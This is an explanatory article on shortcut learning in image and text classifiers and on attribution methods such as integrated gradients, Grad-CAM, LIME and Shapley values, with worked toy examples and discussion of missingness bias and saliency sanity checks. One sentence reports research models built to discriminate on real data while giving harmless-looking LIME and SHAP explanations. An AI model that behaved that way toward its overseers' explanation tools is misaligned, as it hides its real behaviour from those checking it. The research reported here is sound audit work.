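# Tools for finding which data features drive a classifier's predictions

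## What a test score does not show about a classifier

An image or text classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cow" or "camel", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose outcome depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. The network's builders know which examples they used and what share of new examples it gets right, but nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a cow from a camel.

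The test score, the share of test examples a classifier labels correctly, is usually the main evidence that the classifier works, but it is poor evidence of how it works. A *feature* is any property of the input that carries information about the label, such as a region, a texture, a word or a background. Two networks can earn the same score using quite different features, and one of them may fail as soon as the pictures change. Researchers have therefore built tools to identify which features a trained network uses.

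### From input to label

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as two parts joined end to end. The first and far larger part, the feature extractor, turns pixels or words into a list of numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit in the network's last hidden layer, and these numbers are the *deep features*. The second part, the *decision layer*, is linear: it multiplies each deep feature by a weight and adds up the products. For class *c* and input *x*,

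score of *c* = b_c + w_c1·h_1(x) + w_c2·h_2(x) + …

where the h's are the deep features, the w's are the weights for that class and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, 2,048 deep features feed the decision layer. With the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph benchmark that makes about two million weights in the last layer alone, too many for a person to read.

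Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions on the training examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes mathematically which features this procedure favors. It defines a feature as any function *f* from inputs to real numbers, such as one that measures how furry an image is. If the two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and *f* is scaled to mean zero and variance one, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. Nothing else about the feature affects the loss. A tail or a pair of ears is, in the paper's words, "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

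To test the network, builders usually shuffle the collected data and hold part of it back from training, so that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. This is an *i.i.d. test* (short for "independent and identically distributed"). An *out-of-distribution test* uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another country, scans from another hospital, or the same objects in new settings.

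### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a network might learn into four sets, each inside the one before. Their example is a toy problem in which a network must tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons.

Decision rules can be grouped into nested sets. The outermost set contains all possible rules, most of them useless. For example, when the task is to tell stars from moons, the rule "answer *star* whenever the image contains a white pixel" fails because moons contain white pixels too. The next set contains the training solutions, which give the right answers on the training examples. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples of the same kind. The rules that also work on new examples form the set of i.i.d. solutions, and an ordinary benchmark can't narrow the possibilities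 any further. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also works when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. At least three rules would work on both the training images and new images from the same distribution. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars, or location, because the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of the same kind with ease, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were placed so that location no longer indicated the class, which showed that it had learned to use location.

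A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines it as having about the same loss as the intended solution in distribution and a far higher loss out of distribution. Whether a network learns a particular shortcut depends on the type of network as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, could not have used the location shortcut.

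### Cows and camels

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network learns to classify the landscape instead of the animal. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate what a test score does not measure.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cows, 95% of them standing on grass, and 1,000 camels, 95% of them standing on sand. One rule classifies the animals using only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and misclassifies 5% of animals on either background. In a second test, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

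| Rule | Right, of 1,900 animals on usual ground | Right, of 100 on unusual ground | i.i.d. score | Score with backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Shape only | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 95% |

Both rules make 100 mistakes on 2,000 photographs, though mostly on different ones. More test data from the same source would not help, since both rules would still score 95% on two million photographs, only with a smaller margin of error.

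A network could also read both cues and, when they conflict, follow the shape some fraction *p* of the time. The cues conflict on 190 of the 2,000 test pictures, and each cue is right on 95 of those, so the network scores 95% whatever *p* is. On swapped backgrounds it scores 0.95 × *p*, so an i.i.d. score of 95% is compatible with any score from 0% to 95% there. If slightly more than 95% of the animals stood on their usual ground, the background rule would have the higher i.i.d. score, and a builder who chose by that score would choose the shortcut.

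A builder who sorted the ordinary test results by background would see the first rule fail on all 100 animals on unusual ground. But somebody has to suspect the background first and record it for each picture. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, the test set would contain no exceptions, and sorting it would not expose the rule.

Networks with nearly the same test score can make different predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with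 a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in varied settings.

D'Amour and colleagues used the language model BERT to build 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are, differing only in their random seeds. The models' ratings had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. Yet the models differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but behave differently on other data.

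Chance is only part of the explanation, because networks pick up some features more easily than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. In a separate experiment with strings of binary digits, an easy feature sometimes crowded out a harder one that predicted the label better.

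The networks in these experiments are now old, but the problem persists. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes it in classifiers trained in the usual way and explains how it arises. Once a shortcut fits most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens out, and further training does little to make the network learn anything else. The network then overfits to the few exceptions. In the cow example, it would memorise the particular cows on sand and still learn little about what cows look like.

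### "Intended" is the builders' judgement

Nothing in the 2,000 photographs makes shape the right feature. A surveyor could use the same pictures and labels to sort landscapes, and then the background rule would be the intended solution and the animal's shape a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy that builds on their work, also defines shortcuts as relying on unintended features.

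Whether a classifier should rely on a feature depends on its purpose, as examples from medical imaging show. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried real information, perhaps including things the doctor knew that the photograph did not show, so the rule with the best i.i.d. score would have to use them. That rule is no use in a clinic where the classifier is meant to help the doctor decide, because the doctor has not yet marked the skin. Another classifier, trained to find pneumonia in X-rays, learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan.

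A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but is not part of what the label means. Statistics can show that the link holds, but not whether it is part of the label's meaning. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines a label and an attribute as a spurious pair when the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. Grass and a cow's shape both meet that condition for the label "cow", and only a person's knowledge of the task can show that grass is the spurious one.

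Arjovsky and colleagues use stability as a substitute for that knowledge. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference marks the background as unreliable. Builders usually destroy this evidence when they shuffle all the data together before splitting them. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the sources separate and training for a representation on which the same decision layer is the best for every source. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, states the assumption that spurious correlations vary between the sources while relevant ones stay fixed. If the figure were 95% in every country, the method would have no variation to use. Stability also does not show that the builders want the classifier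 to use a feature, since a watermark on every camel photograph from every source would be stable.

Some useful features are ones people would not expect. Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from standard datasets, picked a new class for each at random, and altered the pixels very slightly until a standard network gave that class. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels still reached good accuracy on the original test set, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images too. These features do not explain every small alteration that fools a network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies cases that seem to come from blind spots in one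 network's weights rather than from features of the data.

### What a debugging tool can answer

Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse, and a tool for answering one may not help answer the others.

Whether a network could use a feature depends partly on the data. *UNMASK* first lists the attributes that correlate with the labels, then looks for the smaller group that the trained model exploits. It also depends on what information reaches the inside of the network, which is often more than the network needs. Hermann and Lampinen trained simple linear decoders to recover colour, shape and texture from a network's inner activations. The decoders recovered all three at better than chance even before the network was trained. After the network was trained on one of the features, the other two were harder to recover but still present, although they were unrelated to the label. Finding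 a feature such as grass in a network's activations therefore doesn't prove that it affects the network's predictions.

An *attribution* shows whether the network used a feature on a particular input by dividing that prediction's score among parts of the input, or among training examples. For example, it might assign 60% of the score for "cow" to the grass and 40% to the animal.

*Reliance* is how much a model's output or accuracy changes when someone alters or removes a feature. The direct way to measure it is with a *counterfactual input*, which is changed in only one respect, such as an image of the same cow on sand. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. In the swapped-background test, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 0%, while the shape rule's accuracy stays the same.

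A feature's attribution can differ from how much the prediction relies on it, even in a very small case. For example, a classifier might give a score of 1 for "cow" if it detects grass, a cow's shape, or both, and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a cow in a meadow, a fair division gives each feature half the score. But the score is still 1 if the grass is replaced with sand, or if the cow is removed and the grass is kept, so the prediction does not rely on either feature alone. A builder who read the attribution as reliance would wrongly expect trouble with cows on sandy beaches, and might never test a picture of an empty meadow, which this classifier labels "cow".

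The two measures agree more closely within the decision layer. Because the layer only adds, setting a deep feature to zero lowers the class score by exactly that feature's share. The label may still stay the same if the remaining features give that class the highest score. Wong and colleagues warn that explanations of single examples or single units can mislead people about the model's overall decision process.

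### Where the approach came from

Psychologists met this problem long before deep networks existed. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story they heard from a colleague about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using the walls' colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats could no longer find their way.

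One origin of these tools is Shibani Santurkar's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Machine Learning Beyond Accuracy* (2021). Santurkar starts from adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small to see that make a network go wrong, and explains them by the network's reliance on predictive but brittle features. She takes this as a sign of a wider mismatch between how models succeed on benchmarks and how people imagine they do. Her "features perspective" covers the features a model uses to reach a label as well as the label itself. She asks which features models learn, why they learn them, and how builders can change them during or after training. Jain (2024), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Model Reliability*, a later thesis with the same adviser, Aleksander Mądry, studies why models learn the features they do and attributes much of this to the training dataset,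 particularly where it mislabels or under-represents some groups of examples.

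## Attributing one prediction to parts of the input

An attribution method takes a trained classifier, one input and one class, and returns a number for each part of the input. The parts may be single pixels, square patches, words, or *superpixels*, which are irregular patches of similar colour. For images, software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Some methods need only the classifier's outputs, while others also need access to the network's inner workings to compute derivatives.

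The methods are easiest to compare on a function small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "cow" as

f(a, g) = a + 2g + ag

where a is evidence of an animal and g is evidence of grass. A photograph of a cow in a meadow has a = g = 1, so its score is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The *baseline input*, the reference picture that stands for "feature absent", has a = g = 0 and scores 0. The term ag is an *interaction*: it adds a point only when animal and grass appear together. Nothing in the function settles how much of that point belongs to the animal and how much to the grass, and the methods divide it differently.

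### Gradients and occlusion

A gradient map gives each input value the derivative of the class score with respect to that value:

φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if the value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the derivatives for all pixels together, so a map takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of image size. In the example, the derivative with respect to a is 1 + g = 2, and the derivative with respect to g is 2 + a = 3.

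Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value itself, at the same cost:

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Multiplying each derivative by its input also gives 2 and 3 here, but only because both inputs equal 1. If a were 2, its derivative would still be 2, but the product would be 4. For text, the network first turns each word into a list of numbers, and the method adds up the products for all the numbers in a word's list.

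The two products sum to 5, although the score is only 4, because the animal's product and the grass's product both include the point from the interaction term ag. Without that term, the products would be 1 and 2, which sum to the new score of 3.

Gradients fail in a different way when a score has levels off, or *saturated*. Take the classifier from the previous section that scores 1 for "cow" if it detects grass, a cow's shape, or both. A smooth-sided version is

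f(a, g) = min(1, a + g)

At a = g = 1, a + g is 2, but the score is capped at 1. A slight change to either feature leaves the score unchanged, so both derivatives are zero and the gradient map is blank, even though these two features produce the entire score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

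Occlusion replaces one part of the input and records how far the score drops:

φ_p = f(x) − f(x with part p replaced)

The method needs only the classifier's outputs. It takes one forward pass for the original input and one for each part, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 requires 197 passes. In the example, setting a to zero leaves a score of 2 and setting g to zero leaves 1, so the animal gets an attribution of 2 and the grass gets 3.

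Occlusion agrees with gradient times input here because f is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. In a deep network, the two methods usually give different results. Of the methods in this section, occlusion comes closest to measuring reliance directly, but it removes only one part at a time, so it gives both features of the capped function a score of zero. Removing both features together would show that they matter, but an input with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs to test.

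### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method looks at the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input, instead of only at the input. A builder chooses a baseline x′, blends it into the real input x in small steps, computes the gradient at every step and averages. Multiplying each average by the distance that feature travelled gives the attribution:

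IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, both features equal α at a fraction α of the way along. The derivatives there are 1 + α and 2 + α, and their averages over the path are 1.5 and 2.5. These attributions sum to 4, the change in score from baseline to input. This property is *completeness*:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … = f(x) − f(x′)

By the chain rule, the score changes at each point on the path at a rate equal to the sum of the features' separate contributions. Adding up those rates from start to finish gives the total change in score. On the capped function, both derivatives are 1 for the first half of the path and zero for the rest, so each feature gets 0.5.

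Software replaces the integral with a sum over K steps, typically between 20 and 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. If the software takes the gradient at the end of each step, the sum in the example is 4 + 1/K. A single step gives attributions of 2 and 3, the same as gradient times input, while 50 steps give a total of 4.02. Comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) is therefore a quick check that K is large enough.

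Completeness does not show that the division is right. Giving the animal 4 and the grass 0 would also be complete. Complete attributions also do not measure how much the classifier relies on each part. Integrated gradients give the animal 1.5, but removing the animal lowers the score by 2.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) combine completeness with two other common requirements: a feature the function ignores gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. They prove that, for smooth functions, any method meeting all three requirements gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. In the example, with the gradient taken at the input, the remainder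 is −0.5 for each feature and comes entirely from the ag term. Agreement among several complete methods on a nearly linear model is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of on pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern at each position. The method averages the class score's derivatives over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

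α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij)

Here A^k_ij is the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass. Software then stretches the map to the size of the image.

Suppose the meadow picture has two cells, with the cow on the left and the grass on the right. The animal channel is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the grass channel is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and a and g are their respective totals. The weights are then 2 for the animal channel and 3 for the grass channel, so the map shows 2 on the left and 3 on the right.

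In networks such as ResNet-50, each deep feature is the average of one channel over its grid, so Grad-CAM's channel weight α_k is the decision layer's weight for that feature, divided by Z. Before Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, the map therefore sums to the class score minus the constant b_c. Setting them to zero breaks this equality and hides any part of the picture that counted against the class. The map is also coarse. For a standard image, ResNet-50's final grid has 7 by 7 cells, and each cell depends on much more of the picture than the square it covers.

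In other networks, averaging the derivatives over the grid can highlight places that did not raise the score. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the classifier near one input with a simple additive formula. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts switched off, runs the classifier on each, and fits

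score ≈ φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + φ_2·z_2 + …

where z_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is off. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. The cost is one forward pass per copy, and Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used 1,000 copies per image.

The meadow picture has only four possible copies, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4. A least-squares fit that weighs them equally gives −0.25 + 1.5a + 2.5g, which predicts 3.75 for the full picture instead of 4. LIME usually gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 1.67 and 2.67, and as the weight concentrates further on the full picture they approach 2 and 3. The weighting is a setting that the user chooses, and here it decides how much of the interaction point the fit counts twice. (These figures leave out the small penalty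 on large coefficients that LIME implementations often add.)

Shapley values come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. The procedure starts from the baseline and switches the features on one by one, crediting each with the rise in score when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score with only the features in S present, and d is the number of features, then

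φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. If the animal arrives first it earns 1 and the grass then earns 3. If the grass arrives first it earns 2 and so does the animal. The averages are 1.5 and 2.5. The interaction point always goes to the feature that arrives last, so averaging over the two orders splits it evenly.

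Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions together: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets nothing, and each feature's share in a sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game. Integrated gradients match Shapley values in this example but not in general. For f = a²g with the same input and baseline, the Shapley values of a and g are both ½, while integrated gradients give ⅔ to a and ⅓ to g.

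Exact Shapley values need the score of every subset of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹, so software has to sample. One approach averages over random orders. Another is KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 under the wider name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It fits the same additive formula as LIME, but gives a copy with s of its d features present the weight

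(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. It also forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on the baseline and on the full input. With all possible copies, the fit equals the Shapley values. In the example, the two copies with one feature present have equal weight, the constant must be 0 and the coefficients must sum to 4, so the best fit is again 1.5 and 2.5.

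| Method | Animal | Grass | Sum | Cost for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 2 | 3 | – | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 forward pass, plus 1 per part |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | K forward and backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
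| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 forward pass per copy |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2^d forward passes |

### What counts as absent

All the complete attributions above explain the difference in score between the meadow picture and a picture with neither animal nor grass. If the baseline is instead an empty meadow, with a = 0 and g = 1, its score is 2, which leaves a difference of 2 to explain. Only a changes along the path, and its derivative is 1 + g = 2 throughout, so integrated gradients give the animal 2 and the grass 0.

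With the meadow alone as the baseline, the attribution for the same classifier and photograph no longer includes the grass. It is still complete and correct, because it explains why a cow in a meadow scores higher than the meadow alone. A builder who wants to know whether the classifier uses the meadow needs a baseline that doesn't contain a meadow.

A baseline that averages the training pictures can cause the same problem if nearly all of them share a background. If the baseline has a = 0 and g = 0.95, the grass gets 0.125 out of a difference of 2.1.

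Each common baseline for images makes integrated gradients understate the importance of some features. Many implementations use black, but a pixel that is already black has x_i − x′_i = 0, so it receives zero attribution. The black patches on a black-and-white cow would therefore be missing from the attribution map. The average ImageNet picture is a nearly uniform grey, so using it as the baseline has the same effect on grey pixels. A blurred copy of the input keeps the colours of large areas, so a blurred meadow is still green and its colour receives little attribution.

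Expected gradients averages the attributions over several baselines drawn from the training data, which reduces the problem but multiplies the computation required. With the two baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1), the average attribution is 1.75 for the animal and 1.25 for the grass, so the animal still ranks first.

Computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to score a subset of features. Software can keep those features and fill in the others from reference inputs, even if the combination never occurs in reality, or it can average only over realistic inputs that contain the kept features. The two approaches give different results when features are correlated, as they are whenever a spurious correlation exists.

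Suppose a classifier uses only the grass, f = 2g, and half the photographs show a cow on grass while the other half show neither. For a picture of a cow on grass, filling in from reference photographs gives the grass a credit of 1 and the animal 0. Averaging over realistic photographs gives each of them 0.5, even though the classifier doesn't use the animal, because every photograph with the animal also has grass.

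Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend filling in for almost all uses, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer realistic combinations for risk management, because filling in tests the model on inputs that never occur. For finding shortcuts, the example supports filling in, although this means running the classifier on strange pictures, which causes other errors.

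### Missingness bias

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all run the classifier on inputs with parts missing. Blanking out a region can change the prediction whatever the region contained, because the resulting input is unusual. Suppose any black square lowers the "cow" score by 0.5 because photographs rarely contain black squares. Occlusion then gives the animal 2.5 instead of 2, the grass 3.5 instead of 3, and a patch of empty sky that the classifier does not use 0.5 instead of 0.

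Jain and colleagues named this effect *missingness bias* and measured it on ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches and recorded how ResNet-50's predictions changed. With half of each picture missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Many predictions changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated to its content. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not fully remove the feature, since a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred picture showed.

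The bias made LIME's attributions unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the patches that ranked highest. The rankings agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked patches to see how quickly the predictions changed. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the patches were chosen by LIME's ranking for ResNet-50, its rankings for two other networks, or a random ranking, so a builder could not have used this test to tell whether LIME had identified the patches that drove the predictions.

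One remedy was to use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop a patch without putting anything in its place. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the picture missing, and LIME's ranking for it clearly beat the random one. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out also made LIME's rankings distinguishable from random. But the retrained network may use different features from the one the builders wanted to examine.

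These results date from 2022 and concern small networks, but the bias persists in later ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels as a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The paper also finds the bias in the language model Llama 3.1 8B when words in medical exam questions are replaced with a placeholder.

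Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that get class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs that get it, then

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

The bias is zero when each class's share of the predictions is the same on complete and masked inputs. A two-class model whose predictions split 50 to 50 on complete inputs and 78 to 22 on masked ones has a bias of about 0.17. Because the measure uses only the totals for each class, a model that wrongly switched equal numbers of cases in each direction would also score zero.

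Their correction, MCal, leaves the network as it is and adjusts its list of class scores z:

corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose the matrix W and the constants b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete input as closely as possible. The fitting procedure can't get stuck in a false optimum, because the problem has none. A model with four classes needs only 20 fitted numbers, and every fit took five seconds or less in their tests of training-set size. With 1,000 classes the count rises to about a million, and the correction may fit the examples used to build it but not others. They suggest using a simpler W in such cases.

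The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets, three of images, two of text and three of tables. MCal often left less bias than retraining, changing the architecture or filling the gaps differently, and it did not reduce accuracy. On the brain scans, it also improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings, in that keeping only the highest-ranked patches preserved more of the model's original confidence. Retraining worked unevenly, leaving a bias of 0.0007 on the brain scans but 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of exam questions.

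These comparisons favour MCal in one respect, because they use a separate correction for each masking rate, such as 10% or 20% of the input. A single correction for all rates typically did worse than retraining, although it sometimes did better in longer training runs on the tabular data. MCal also rewards the corrected model for guessing the original answer when the mask covers the evidence. As with retraining, its attributions describe a modified model, so builders should confirm any findings on the original.

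People can also exploit the bias. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. This works because masked inputs differ from real ones, so a model can treat them differently.

### What to state when publishing an attribution

Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, includes most of these methods, and the SHAP package specialises in Shapley values. Both can produce a heatmap in a few lines of code. A user who accepts the default settings is still choosing a baseline and what it means for a feature to be "absent", perhaps without realising it.

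Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions. It is their own proposal and not an agreed standard. The first items fix what the numbers explain:

- the model and the exact output, since a class score and a probability can give different attributions
- the parts of the input that count as features, and whether the picture shows signed, absolute or rescaled values
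- the baseline, or the collection of reference inputs.

The next items describe the calculation: how the method represents absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the method's properties, such as completeness, and the number of steps or samples, with random seeds. The remaining items are evidence that the attributions depend on the trained model, at least one measure each of accuracy and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, the sample entry lists the predicted class's score before conversion to a probability, a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels, a straight path of 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

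These details matter most when two methods disagree, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same parts, use the same baseline and definition of an absent feature, and have run for enough steps or samples. In the meadow picture, integrated gradients ranks the grass above the animal with one baseline and below it with another, so a reader with only the two rankings can't tell which feature the classifier uses more.

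## Whether attribution maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut

A builder who suspects a shortcut can test for it directly, but a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find. Heatmaps seem suited to finding one, because a builder can look through them, notice a bright region that has no bearing on the label, and investigate. This only works if the maps depend on what the network learned and the builder can tell a network that uses the shortcut from one that doesn't. Since 2018, researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on small image networks.

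### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each step they recomputed the maps for the same pictures. A map that stays the same cannot help with debugging, because it does not depend on anything the network learned.

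Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the check because their maps stayed nearly the same throughout. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost its correlation with the original ranking almost at once, although a person could still make out the bird after several steps of randomizing the weights. Random weights scramble the gradients, but both methods multiply them by pixel values or distances from the baseline, which keep the outline of the picture.

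For the other check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled training examples right. The networks had memorised these examples and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. In the integrated-gradients maps, many attributions changed sign but the digit was still clearly visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation.

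Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no trained model or training data. Edges often coincide with the object, so a person who expects the network to rely on the object will find the map convincing.

Later authors disputed how much the checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recast the question in causal terms and argued that the choice of tasks confounds the results. For example, a picture of a digit on a black background contains nothing else to mark, so two quite different networks may both produce maps of the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, and that the outcome depends on how the experimenter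 randomises them.

Passing these checks is also weak evidence for a method, because one that returned random noise, different for every set of weights, would pass. The checks can rule a method out, and researchers still use them to do so. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the weight check to the maps of its own new network.

### A planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution maps on bugs they had created. They grouped the bugs by where they arise. Data bugs are faults in the training examples, such as wrong labels or a spurious correlation. Model bugs are faults in the weights, for instance when a coding error resets them. Test-time bugs occur when a sound network receives inputs unlike its training data.

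To create the spurious correlation, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network still gave the expected label 97% of the time when shown skies and bamboo forests without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background.

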